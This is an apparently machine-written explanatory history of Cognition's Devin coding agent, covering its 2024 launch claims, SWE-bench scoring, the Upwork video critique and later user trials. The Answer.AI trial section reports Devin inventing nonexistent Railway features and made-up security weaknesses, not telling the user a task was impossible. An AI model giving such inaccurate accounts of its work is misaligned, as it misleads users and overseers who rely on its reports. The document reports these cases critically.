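# The launch of Devin, Cognition's "first AI software engineer"

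## What Cognition announced in March 2024

Devin is a program that takes instructions for a software task in plain English and tries to do the whole job, from reading the existing code to changing it and testing the result. The startup Cognition announced it on 12 March 2024 and called it the first AI software engineer. The most widely repeated figure was its score of 13.86% on SWE-bench, a test made up of real bug reports and feature requests, where the best earlier result was 1.96%. One of the launch videos, in which Devin fixes a bug in a public code library, had more than 30 million views on the social network X by January 2026, according to *Cognition*, a company profile by Yuan and Chen last updated in February 2026. Devin was still Cognition's main product at that point.

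### From code completion to coding agents

Devin runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from huge amounts of text and code and generates both in response to a prompt. An LLM by itself can only produce text, so a programmer who asks one for code has to paste the answer into the project, run it, and return with any error message. A coding agent automates these steps. It combines the LLM with ordinary software, called the scaffold, which reads the model's output as commands to open a file, change lines, or run tests. The scaffold executes each command and adds the result to the prompt, which the model uses to produce the next command. This repeats until the model ends the task or the time runs out.

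Few programmers worked that way in early 2024. The familiar tool was GitHub Copilot, on the market since 2021, which suggests the next few lines in the code editor as the programmer types. The programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion but, as Yuan and Chen point out, still has to plan the task, find the right place in the code, debug and see the change through review. A bad suggestion from Copilot wastes a few seconds, while an agent that misreads the task in its first minute can spend the next hour building on the mistake. Its user therefore needs a way to notice the error.

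Much of the work that people give coding agents is on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A GitHub issue is a written report of a bug or a request for a feature. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. A repair usually starts with an issue and ends with a pull request. Each of SWE-bench's 2,294 problems consists of an issue and the pull request that resolved it, according to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024).

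### The company and the product

Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan founded Cognition in November 2023, according to their LinkedIn pages, as cited by Turing Post. All three had won gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the world programming contest for school pupils, and Wu won it three times. Wu later co-founded Lunchclub, an AI-powered networking service, Hao worked as an engineer at Scale AI, and Yan left Harvard in 2023 to start Cognition. By Cognition's count, its founding team had won ten of these gold medals. The company came out of secrecy with $21 million from investors.

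Nearly every early account of the company mentioned the medals. They show great skill at short, precisely stated problems, a much narrower task than software engineering, but Wu saw a closer link between that skill and Cognition's work. He told Bloomberg that teaching an AI to program is a "very deep algorithmic problem" in which the system must look several steps ahead, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Cognition launches Devin, a generative AI-powered coding engineer* (2024).

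The user talks to Devin in a chat window. Devin has a shell for running typed commands, a code editor and a web browser, all inside a sandbox, an isolated computer where a mistake cannot damage the user's own machine. Devin starts by making a step-by-step plan. The user can watch it run commands, edit code and work through the plan, and can type a correction at any point.

Wu demonstrated this at a developers' conference later in 2024. He asked Devin for a game in which the player sees two faces and one name and picks the face that matches. According to AI Engineer, Devin wrote a plan, created a directory, started a web application, read the file of names and put a first version online after a few minutes. The photographs still had the names printed on them, which gave away the answers. Wu conceded that his request might have been too loose. He could see the mistake at a glance and sent another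 message in the chat to fix it.

### One task, step by step

Wu's launch post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (2024), includes a fix for a bug in the logarithm calculations of SymPy, a Python library that does algebra with symbols. The issue comes from SWE-bench.

Devin first set up the code environment. A library like SymPy needs suitable versions of Python and other packages before it will run, and setting these up can take newcomers to a project an afternoon. Next, Devin reproduced the bug by running code that triggered the wrong behaviour described in the report. Without this step, an agent has nothing to compare its fix with. Devin then edited the library's code and tested the edit. According to Wu, nobody helped it.

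The written account ends there and leaves out any mistakes Devin made. Cognition's report, published three days later, describes one from another task, in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Devin copied a line of code suggested in the issue word for word, although the line used a variable that did not exist yet at that point in the program. Devin then ran the tests, got errors, corrected the file and reran the tests successfully, whereas a completion tool would have left the error for the programmer to find.

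In the post's other demonstrations, Devin learned from a blog post how to generate images with hidden messages. It built a website that simulates the Game of Life, a well-known mathematical toy, and put it online, adding features as the user asked for them. It found and fixed bugs in the code for an open-source book on competitive programming. Given only a link to a research project's code, it set up further training for a language model. It also started work on a GitHub issue from just a link, after gathering the context it needed.

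Cognition chose both these tasks and the runs it showed. In his round-up *On Devin*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, assumed by default that the demos were "supremely cherry-picked", but he still judged Devin far ahead of known earlier attempts at carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors. These judgments are compatible, because a selected video shows that a system can do something once but not how often it fails.

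### Four claims, and one without evidence

Cognition said that Devin was the first AI software engineer, had the best score on SWE-bench, had completed real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, and had passed engineering interviews at AI companies.

Cognition published a report and Devin's code edits to support the benchmark score, and a video to support the Upwork claim. It appears to have published no evidence for the interview claim. Neither the launch post nor the technical report mentions the interviews, and Cognition did not name the companies, release the questions or explain what counted as a pass. Almost two years later, Yuan and Chen could still only repeat it as the company's claim. Even a documented pass would be hard to interpret, because employers design interviews to sort human candidates, and an LLM's training data may have included similar questions. The interview claim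 is best left out of any assessment of what Devin could do.

### Was Devin the first?

Three open-source projects from 2023 have a better claim to the word than the launch publicity suggested.

Auto-GPT came earliest. Its developers presented a demo dated 16 April 2023 and described the program as "one of the first examples of GPT-4 running fully autonomously". GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model at the time. The user set a goal, and the program chained model outputs together to reach it. E2B's *Experimental attempt to make GPT4 fully autonomous* lists searching the web, writing files and running Python programs among its abilities. The basic loop of an agent was therefore in public use eleven months before Devin. But Auto-GPT was a general-purpose experiment, and its developers warned that it might do badly in complex business settings.

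Anton Osika created the GPT-Engineer code repository on 29 April 2023. GPT-Engineer's *Repository Overview* gives its purpose as using GPT-4 "to automate the process of software engineering", which is nearly the same as Cognition's slogan. The user describes what the software should do, and the program asks for clarification and then generates an entire codebase. According to GPT-Engineer's documentation, a second mode changes existing code based on written instructions.

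Sweep is the hardest case for Cognition's claim that Devin was the first. It launched on Product Hunt on 14 July 2023, according to hunted.space, and its makers called it an "AI-powered junior developer". It turned GitHub issues into pull requests, responded to reviewers' comments and, as its makers told Product Hunt, fixed its code when the project's automatic tests failed. Sweep was a working product, and its founders put total usage at around 100 pull requests a day in a September 2023 interview, *Sweep Founders Share Learnings from Building an AI Coding Assistant* (Tizkova, 2023).

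According to a copy of its early documentation, however, Sweep could not handle changes to more than three files or 150 lines, or any task that needed access to an outside service. Sweep's founders told Tizkova that the agent worked in a linear and fairly constrained way, and that when something went wrong, the practical fix was to restart the whole process.

If "first AI software engineer" means the first AI product to take a software task from written report to proposed fix, the claim is false, because Sweep was doing that eight months earlier under almost the same job title. Devin was new in applying Auto-GPT's open-ended loop, where the model chooses each next step, to the kind of work Sweep did, on its own computer with a browser and a shell, while the user watched and steered. None of the three older projects described itself in those terms. One commenter under *On Devin* had expected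 the step from Auto-GPT to Devin to come sooner, but decided in hindsight that turning such an idea into a product takes that long, which seems about right.

### What outsiders could not check

Almost nobody could try Devin in March 2024. Engineers had to join a waitlist, and SiliconANGLE reported that access was limited to a private preview and a few chosen journalists. Gergely Orosz, a former engineering manager whose newsletter many programmers read, had to go by the videos and the word of people with access. His verdict, which LeadDev quotes, was that Devin looked like an advanced agent able to switch between certain tools, and that it felt like "a heavily work-in-progress prototype". He put the larger doubt in a headline, *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs – or a marketing stunt?*

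The code was closed too, and at launch Cognition did not disclose which LLM Devin used. Yuan and Chen later wrote that early versions relied on leading models from other companies, such as GPT-4 Turbo. If any developer could rent the same model, Cognition's contribution to the launch results was mostly the scaffold around it, and a competitor could hope to build another.

Little public information is available about Devin's safety. The 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent systems hosted at MIT, includes an entry titled *Devin*, which dates from after the launch, when anyone could buy access. The entry lists "None" for both safety evaluations by the developer and outside red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and "Unknown" for Cognition's safety policies. The index can only record what a company makes public, so Cognition may have run tests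 it did not disclose. The entry does list two modest safeguards. Devin offers to wait for the user's confirmation on complex tasks, and it keeps a log of its work.

In *On Devin*, Mowshowitz asked how anyone could give such a program a command line and let it run code from arbitrary places on the internet without risking their files, accounts and money. The sandbox removes part of this risk because Devin works on a separate computer, but it doesn't protect an account once the user has given Devin the password.

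### Early reactions

Some people in the industry were delighted. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it the first demo of any agent that seemed to "cross the threshold of what is human level and works reliably". The videos could not show that Devin worked reliably. Programmers on the discussion site Slashdot were unimpressed by the benchmark result. One wrote under Slashdot's *Cognition Emerges From Stealth To Launch AI Software Engineer 'Devin'* that anyone who got about 15% of their tasks right would lose their job, and that Cognition had "a bad intern, at best". Others in the thread worried about their careers.

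The most influential comment came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had also run AI at Tesla. "In my mind, automating software engineering will look similar to automating driving", he wrote on X, in a post that the online community Future of Coding (2024) discussed that month. Developing.dev's *How AI Will Affect Your Career* retells the progression in self-driving cars: the human does everything at first, then the software takes over small, well-defined jobs such as keeping the car in its lane, and the human gradually moves from driving to overseeing. Karpathy expected programmers to make the same move, and thought the code editor would have to change substantially to suit it. The Neuron's *Devin* reprints the end of his post, where he wrote that software engineering would come to look "a lot more like supervising the automation", with the human supplying high-level commands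 and ideas in English.

A programmer at Future of Coding objected to the comparison, arguing that the goal of driving is trivial to explain (get to this place, obey the traffic rules, hit nothing) but the goal of any software beyond a demo is not. No tool the programmer had seen had begun to solve the problem of explaining such a goal to an agent in ordinary English. The programmer was building a structured language for this purpose and so had an interest in the answer, but Wu's guessing game, with the names left on the photographs, is a small example of the same difficulty.

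In his post, Karpathy made a forecast about the profession and did not vouch for Devin as a finished tool. In early 2026 he wrote, in a post that NewsX reported, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December", meaning December 2025, twenty-one months after Cognition's announcement.

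## The SWE-bench score and the coding agents that followed

Outsiders could check the 13.86% SWE-bench score better than anything else in the launch, because other people had built the test and Cognition published both its method and Devin's code edits.

### How SWE-bench scores a fix

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its 2,294 problems from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. It includes only merged pull requests that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. The web framework Django accounts for 850 of the problems, more than a third, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026).

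The system under test gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the repair. It has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The scoring program applies the patch and runs the tests that the human fix turned from failing to passing, plus a median of 51 others that check whether existing features still work. Every test must pass for the issue to count as solved. The system never sees the new tests. An average project in the set has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, and the average human fix changes 33 lines, so much of the difficulty is in finding where to make the change.

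### Cognition's test of Devin

To save time, Cognition tested Devin on a random sample of 570 issues, about a quarter of the total. Devin got a standard prompt with the issue's description and no further help. Because a project's later history contains the human fix, Cognition deleted the history after the starting point and removed the link to the copy on GitHub. It also installed the right Python packages in advance, so the score doesn't cover setup, which Devin did for itself in the SymPy demonstration. Devin had up to 45 minutes for each issue. Cognition then restored the test files in case Devin had changed them, took the remaining edits as the patch, and ran the official tests.

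Devin resolved 79 of the 570 issues, or 13.86%. A different random sample would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error is the square root of 0.1386 × 0.8614 / 570, or about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 2.8 points. Devin's score on all 2,294 issues would therefore probably have fallen between 11% and 17%. This margin accounts only for which issues were sampled. An LLM can also solve an issue on one attempt and miss it on the next, and Cognition gave one result per issue.

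### Where Devin succeeded and failed

Cognition said that 72% of the successful runs took more than ten minutes, and took this as a sign that repeated attempts help. That may be right, but Cognition gave no matching figure for the failed runs. Long runs were mostly a bad sign for the agent in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), whose successful runs took a median of 12 steps while its failed runs averaged 21.

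Devin copied a faulty line from scikit-learn issue 10870, then repaired it and resolved the issue. Its success depended on luck, because the person who filed the issue had included the test code that exposed the bad line, and few bug reports come with a test.

Devin failed scikit-learn issue 10774, which called for adding the same return option to all of the library's dataset loaders. It made the change correctly in several files, including one that the human fix had left out, but it missed `lfw.py` and `rcv1.py` and so scored zero. A colleague reviewing that pull request would have pointed out the two missing files and soon had a finished change. Devin was much further from a correct fix on a SymPy issue about comparing rounded numbers, where it edited the wrong class and changed one comparison operator when the fix needed to change four.

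Cognition also gave Devin the final tests for 100 sampled issues, and the success rate rose to 23%. With so few issues, the margin of error runs from about 15% to 31%, and Cognition said the result could not be compared with ordinary SWE-bench scores. For one Django issue, Devin used the test for ordinary debugging. It added a print statement, ran the test and worked out the repair from the output. For another, Django 16983, the test supplied information that the issue lacked. It passes only if the program emits an error message with one exact wording, which no programmer could have guessed from the issue. Some of the 86% of issues that Devin failed without the tests were therefore impossible for anyone to solve, though Cognition did not estimate how many.

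### Sevenfold or threefold

Both figures that Cognition compared with Devin's came from the original SWE-bench experiments with Claude 2, an Anthropic model. Claude 2 had no agent loop, so it received the issue and some files, wrote one patch, and could not run the code or look at other files.

For the 1.96% result, a standard text-search method called BM25 picked Claude 2's files by matching words in the issue. At the prompt length that gave Claude 2 its best score, the search found at least one of the files that needed editing in only about 35% of cases, according to Jimenez and colleagues. For the 4.80% result, the researchers gave Claude 2 the files that the human fix had changed. Devin's score is about seven times the first result and about three times the second.

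Wu's launch post confused the two baseline scores. Its headline comparison was with the 1.96%, but Wu wrote in a footnote that "all other models were assisted", meaning that they had been told which files to edit. Of the two scores, only the 4.80% was achieved with that help, so a reader who believed the footnote would think that Devin had scored seven times as high as an assisted model. Three days later, Cognition labelled both figures correctly in its technical report, conceded that neither was strictly comparable with an agent's score, and used the higher one in its chart.

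Even the threefold gain has several possible causes. Devin could search the whole project, run code, read the errors and spend 45 minutes on an issue, and it may have had a better model. Newer models alone were raising the baseline. A version of Claude 3 Opus dated two weeks before the launch later scored 3.79% in the BM25 set-up, nearly double Claude 2's result. Cognition did not publish a test that kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold, which would be needed to separate their effects.

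### Which LLM was it?

Cognition appears never to have named the LLM behind Devin's 13.86% score. The technical report mentions Devin's "underlying models" only in passing. GPT-4 Turbo is a reasonable guess, since Yuan and Chen mention it in connection with early versions.

Six months later, Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024) described Devin as a compound system that made separate model calls to plan, act, evaluate and use tools. Cognition built a simplified version for the review, and its results on the company's internal benchmark improved when OpenAI's o1 series replaced GPT-4o in several parts of the system. The customer version used models that Cognition had trained further on its own data, and it scored 74.2% on the same benchmark. Devin was therefore more than a scaffold around another company's model by September 2024, but it is unknown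 whether this was already true in March.

Cognition has kept changing the mix of models in Devin. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, Cognition said it was adding the model to Devin the same day. Cognition also has its own coding model, SWE-2, which it made by further training the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). Engineers have to tune the scaffold's prompts, tool definitions and safeguards to each new model. Cognition said in an interview with Anthropic that roughly 50 to 70 engineers do this work.

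### The open projects answer

Within weeks, programmers could download several imitations of Devin and rivals to it. SWE-agent, from the Princeton group that created SWE-bench, is the most relevant here because its developers ran the comparison that Cognition had not run.

With BM25 retrieval and a single answer, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% of the full benchmark. Inside SWE-agent, the same model resolved 12.47%, or 286 of the 2,294 issues. The scaffold alone multiplied the score by more than nine, a bigger jump than the sevenfold one in Cognition's announcement.

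The same researchers then tested parts of the scaffold separately on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained bug fixes that is cheaper to run. GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.67% there with BM25, 11.0% with an ordinary Linux command line and an example to follow, and 18.0% with SWE-agent's purpose-built commands. The agent sees 100 lines of a file at a time, since showing the whole file lowered the score to 12.7%. It can replace a block of lines with a single command, and without that editor the score fell to 10.3%. A checker rejects any edit that introduces a syntax error and prompts the model to try again, which raised the score by three points. A search tool that showed matches one at a time, as a human's code editor does, produced worse results than no search tool, because the model would page through every match until it ran out of budget.

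SWE-agent's score of 12.47% is within the 11% to 17% range for Devin, so the two scores do not show that either agent was better. The Princeton group had a head start because it had built the benchmark, but it used a model that anyone could pay to use and capped spending at $4 an issue. This suggests that very little of Devin's lead on SWE-bench was hard to copy.

OpenDevin, later renamed OpenHands, was a more direct reply. Its developers wanted an open version of the whole product. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li et al., 2024) credits Devin as the initial inspiration and reports a score of 26.0% on SWE-bench Lite with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at an average cost of $1.10 an issue. That score isn't directly comparable to Devin's 13.86%, because Lite is a different and easier set of issues. SWE-agent scored 18.0% on Lite and 12.47% on the full benchmark. Wang and colleagues used Lite because a full run would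 have cost about $6,900. Their results also depended heavily on the model, with the same agent scoring 22.0% with GPT-4o and 7.0% with the small GPT-4o mini.

Devika, the third well-known project, had a first version after about 20 hours of work, according to Tizkova's *Open-Source Alternatives to Devin*. Its demo was the Game of Life, which Cognition had also used. Tizkova gives no SWE-bench score for Devika, and a demo of a well-known toy program is weak evidence of its ability. Tizkova also credits another open agent, AutoCodeRover, with about 16% on the full benchmark and 22% on Lite. Wang and colleagues list it at 19.0% on Lite, so Tizkova's 16% figure also warrants some caution.

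The rest of Devin took longer to reproduce than its SWE-bench score. By the time of their paper, Wang and colleagues' project had more than 2,100 contributions from over 188 people. The Decoder had reported at Devin's launch that Andrew Kean Gao, a student with early access, saw the infrastructure around the AI as the standout feature, including the interface and the way a user could interrupt Devin's work.

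### What was wrong with the test

Every SWE-bench problem comes from a public project, so the human fix may have been in an LLM's training data. Cognition admitted this about Devin and replied that the baselines had the same advantage. That supports the comparison, but the 13.86% still may not show how Devin would do on unseen code. There was little early evidence that this exposure inflated scores. Jimenez and colleagues compared results on issues from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models. GPT-4 was the exception, but it was tested on only a quarter of the issues.

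Devin could also have looked up a fix online, but Cognition read through the successful runs by hand and found no case of this. The research group Epoch AI now prevents the problem by blocking network access in its own tests, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

Some of the benchmark's tests were flawed. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 with clear descriptions and fair tests. AI companies quoted scores on this set, SWE-bench Verified, in their launches for a year and a half after its release in August 2024. OpenAI then stopped using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is the fullest public audit of the benchmark. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were at fault.

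Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. In one problem from the code checker Pylint, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In a SymPy problem, the tests cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description. About 82 problems are flawed, or 16% of the full set of 500, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated. A model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%.

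Some models had prior exposure to the solutions. OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recall particular problems, and all three reproduced details of the human fixes. Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

Impossible tests lowered Devin's 2024 score, while any memorised fixes raised it. Nobody has measured either effect for Devin, but SWE-agent ran on the same benchmark with the same faults, so the near-tie between the two agents is more trustworthy than either percentage.

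A patch can also pass every test and still be poor code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests as if deciding whether to accept them. The maintainers would have rejected many that passed the tests.

### FrontierCode and the scores now

Cognition built its own benchmark around that complaint. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers listed the flaws that would make them reject a change. A solution with any of these flaws scores zero, and the others earn points for qualities such as readable code and a sensible choice of tests.

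One task is to write a helper function that prints warnings and use it everywhere in the project. For messages of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output is identical, so the solution would pass an ordinary test, but it fails the maintainer's rules because anyone who later changes the helper will break half of each multi-line message. FrontierCode also addresses the Django 16983 problem by using an LLM to adapt the tests to the names and wording in a solution before running them.

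The leading model on FrontierCode's first version, in June 2026, was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored only 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Soon afterwards, Claude Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest subset, and people at Cognition at first suspected a bug, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*.

The current version dates from 27 October 2026. Its tasks come from more projects and require larger changes. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) also newly emphasises thoroughness. If an issue reports a bug in one place and a neighbouring place has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Devin made a similar mistake on the scikit-learn datasets in 2024. Claude Opus 5.5 led at release with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%.

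Scores in the table below are comparable only where the test is the same, down to the version and the set of issues.

| Date | Agent or model | Test | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Devin | SWE-bench, random 570 issues | 13.86% | Cognition |
| May 2024 | SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-bench, all 2,294 issues | 12.47% | Yang and colleagues |
| 2024 | OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Lite, 300 issues | 26.0% | Wang and colleagues |
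| February 2026 | Best model at the time | SWE-bench Verified, 500 issues | 80.9% | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | FrontierCode 1.0, 100 hardest tasks | 34.3% | Lu and colleagues |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCode 1.1, 100 hardest tasks | 53.3% | Cognition |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% | Cognition |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCode 2.0 | 42.8% | Cognition |

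Cognition sells a coding agent and now also runs a test of coding agents, whose tasks it keeps private so that models cannot train on them. Outsiders therefore have to take much about the test on trust. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* gives the previous version the label "Not enough info", while Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". There is no sign that Cognition has tilted the new version towards its own model, SWE-2. That model scored 50.0% on version 1.1, within five points of the leader, and 23.9% on version 2.0, where it came sixth of the eight models Cognition listed.

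## The Upwork video and the first outside trials

Cognition's evidence that Devin had completed real jobs on Upwork was a single video. Wu described it modestly in his launch post, saying that Devin writes and debugs code to run a computer vision model, samples the resulting data and compiles a report.

### The job and the video

The client wanted to run existing models from a public GitHub repository that detect road damage in photographs, and asked for "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS", meaning on a server rented from Amazon. The games and digital art site 80 Level reprinted the request in *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*. According to 80 Level, Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence, about running the models, and told it to "figure it out", leaving out the request for instructions and the mention of the Amazon server.

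Devin made a plan, installed the software, wrote code, fixed errors and got a model running. It finished with a report on a sample of the results. Cognition went further in its description of the video, promising that viewers could watch Devin get paid for doing work.

80 Level also identifies the client as Felipe, who makes YouTube videos about computer vision, but nothing else seems to confirm that he posted the job.

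### The Internet of Bugs critique

Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, criticized the video in April 2024. He uses AI coding tools himself and did not object to the idea of a coding agent. His main complaint was that the client needed instructions for setting up a server, but Devin produced a report on sample images. Cognition had shortened the client's request before giving it to Devin, so the mismatch was a fault in the demonstration and is little evidence of whether Devin could have written the instructions.

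The bug fixing was also less than it seemed, because Devin had written the faulty files itself. It appears to repair errors in the client's repository, but Brown looked for the files there and found that the repository didn't contain them. In his newsletter item *Updates* (2025), Brown recalled that this surprised him, because he had thought it perfectly reasonable that an LLM could debug real code. Wu's phrase "writes and debugs code" covers what Devin did, since programmers debug their own work all the time. But many viewers would have thought Devin was repairing a stranger's code, which is harder because the programmer has to understand it first.

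Devin may not have needed to write any code. The repository's README, the file that explains how to use a project, already had instructions for running the models. Brown found that they still worked after he changed one line, and he completed the client's task in about 30 minutes. Devin could have run a couple of existing scripts but wrote new code instead, and some of it was clumsy. For example, one command took the first five lines of a file and then the last five of those five, so the second step did nothing.

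The job looks quick in the video, but the timestamps in Devin's chat span many hours and run into the next day. Devin may have spent some of that time waiting for a person to reply. Its actual working time is unknown, so the comparison with Brown's 30 minutes is rough.

Brown's evidence shows that the description was false, since the video doesn't show Devin completing the client's job or getting paid for it. Brown called this "just a lie", which is harder to establish because it depends on what the description's writer knew. His critique doesn't show that Cognition faked the footage. In *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, Tangermann quotes Brown as finding Devin's work "kind of impressive" when taken on its own terms. The critique also has no bearing on the SWE-bench score, which Cognition obtained in a separate test.

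One defence of Devin in online arguments among programmers about the critique was that it could take a day over an hour's job and still cost far less than an engineer. Others answered that somebody has to review the result, and that reading bad code can be more tiring than writing good code. Another defence was that people with early access had praised Devin on X, but hardly anyone else could get access to check. Another commenter pointed out that the engineer who narrates the video may not have written the description, so the engineer may not be to blame for it, although Cognition did publish it.

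Devansh, an AI researcher cited by 80 Level, noticed the words "road damage" in the search box on screen, which suggests that Cognition had searched for this kind of job. 80 Level considered this normal for promotional material. Cognition does not appear to have replied to Brown publicly.

### Answer.AI's twenty tasks

Better evidence came only after Cognition opened Devin to any team willing to pay $500 a month, in December 2024. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) described 20 tasks they gave Devin at the research lab Answer.AI and counted three successes, three inconclusive results and 14 failures. The following breakdown is based on their appendix, which lists every task.

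| Type of task | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Do research | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Change existing code | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All tasks | 3 | 3 | 14 | 20 |

The trial began well. The first task was to copy data from Notion, an app for notes and databases, into a Google Sheet. Devin read the documentation for both services, worked out what access it needed, and then guided the tester through Google's settings, menu by menu, to create the credentials. After about an hour, Devin sent a link to a correctly formatted sheet. The tester had spent only a few minutes on the task. The code was wordy but it worked. Whitaker also used his phone to get Devin to write a program that successfully tracked the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn.

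The best-known of the other tasks involved Railway, a service that hosts web applications. The tester wanted several applications in a single deployment so that they could share a database. Railway doesn't support this. Devin spent more than a day trying various approaches and made up Railway features, instead of saying that the job couldn't be done. Tangermann used this as his example of Devin's poor performance, but the testers scored it as inconclusive because they had set an impossible task.

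In one of the 14 failures, a tester asked Devin to add a feature that would compare user input with values in a database and show a warning if they differed. The tester spent several hours trying to get Devin's version to work, gave up, and wrote the feature by hand in about 90 minutes.

Other failures were harder to spot. Devin built a small web page with what looked like a custom colour theme. When the tester tried to change the colours, they found that the theme did nothing and the page had been showing the default colours. In another task, a tester who suspected the set-up script wanted to know why a login method wasn't working on a server. The cause was elsewhere, but Devin kept looking at the script and never suggested other causes.

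Husain and colleagues were most bothered that they couldn't predict which tasks would work. Devin failed at some that resembled its early successes. This unpredictability matters more than the low success rate, because a user who knew which jobs would succeed could hand over only those. Devin had 17 unsuccessful attempts and three successes. At that rate, a user who can't tell which jobs will succeed saves work overall only if the average success saves nearly six times as much work as the average unsuccessful attempt wastes. Whitaker thought the savings were too small for that, writing that the tasks Devin could do were "so small and well-defined that I may as well do them myself".

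### How much the trial can show

Twenty tasks are a small sample. If they were a random selection of the lab's work, three successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 36% for Devin's success rate. The scoring also involved judgment. The research success was a plan for a chat bot. Its code was not fully correct, but the tester counted it because the aim had been to get a general idea. In a security review, Devin found some real weaknesses and made up others, and the testers called the result inconclusive.

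The testers also used some unusual tools. Six of the 14 failures involved nbdev, a system for writing Python projects in notebooks, or FastHTML, a framework for building websites in Python. LLMs are trained on much less code for these than for popular alternatives. But without those six, Devin still succeeded at only 3 of the remaining 14 tasks, or 21%, so unfamiliar tools can explain only part of the result. Husain added that he had given Devin plenty of documentation and examples, and hadn't had this trouble with Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, where he could correct the model in smaller steps.

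Husain and colleagues preferred Cursor for their own work and used it to finish one of the tasks that Devin had failed. They didn't run all 20 tasks in Cursor or another agent, so the trial doesn't show how Devin compares with its rivals. The 15% figure dates from the turn of 2025, and Devin's models have changed a great deal since.

A Stanford researcher who builds agents read the Answer.AI post and recognised the problems from a month with Devin. *Hands-on Experience with Devin* contrasts Answer.AI's 3 successes out of 20 with the best score on SWE-bench Lite, which had risen from 0.33% in October 2023 to 55% by the start of 2025. The researcher sorted the failures into types such as poor communication, poor planning and unawareness of the limits of the working environment. The Railway case would fall under the last of these. Users often change their minds as they see the work, which doesn't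 happen with a fixed benchmark issue. This conclusion suited the researcher, whose own project was about agents that collaborate with people, but it fits what the Answer.AI testers described. The researcher still called Devin "a solid step" towards useful agents.

### One engineer, two verdicts

An engineer at the AI company Liquid AI had reached a similar result a few weeks before Answer.AI. *Testing Devin* (2024) describes ten tasks on the company's chat application, for which Devin used $212 of credits. Only the simplest task succeeded completely. It was to create a stand-in for the database software so that tests could run without a real database. The engineer made some review comments and merged Devin's pull request unchanged. On another task, Devin produced a decent draft that the engineer finished. The other eight produced either no working pull request or one that didn't solve the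 problem, even after several rounds of corrections. The engineer judged Devin "way worse than me + Claude" in both speed and correctness.

By April 2025 the same engineer was paying for a second subscription for personal projects. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares using Devin to having three to five interns for each engineer and calls $500 a month a good investment.

Most of the change was in how the engineer used Devin. The engineer now expected it to complete 30–50% of a job and planned to finish the rest. When Devin got stuck testing a complicated function, the engineer split the function into smaller ones that were easier to test. When several designs seemed possible, the engineer gave each to a separate copy of Devin, compared the results and continued with one. The copies ran on Cognition's computers, so they could keep working while the engineer was away. The limit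 was about five copies, because the engineer had to finish everything they started.

Devin may also have improved over those four months, but the engineer did not report running the ten tasks again. The second post also has complaints, including that Devin still couldn't correctly add Storybook, a common tool for viewing parts of a web page separately, to a nearly empty project. In December, a job that Devin left half done would have counted as a partial success at best. The two posts therefore give fairly similar accounts of what Devin could do, but differ on whether that was worth paying for.

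### Later trials

Devin tended to make a good first impression. After about a week, a writer at the business newsletter Every called it "almost impossibly futuristic" in *Coding with Devin*, and testers at Answer.AI and Liquid AI were also impressed at first. Reports that describe the whole job are more useful than these first impressions.

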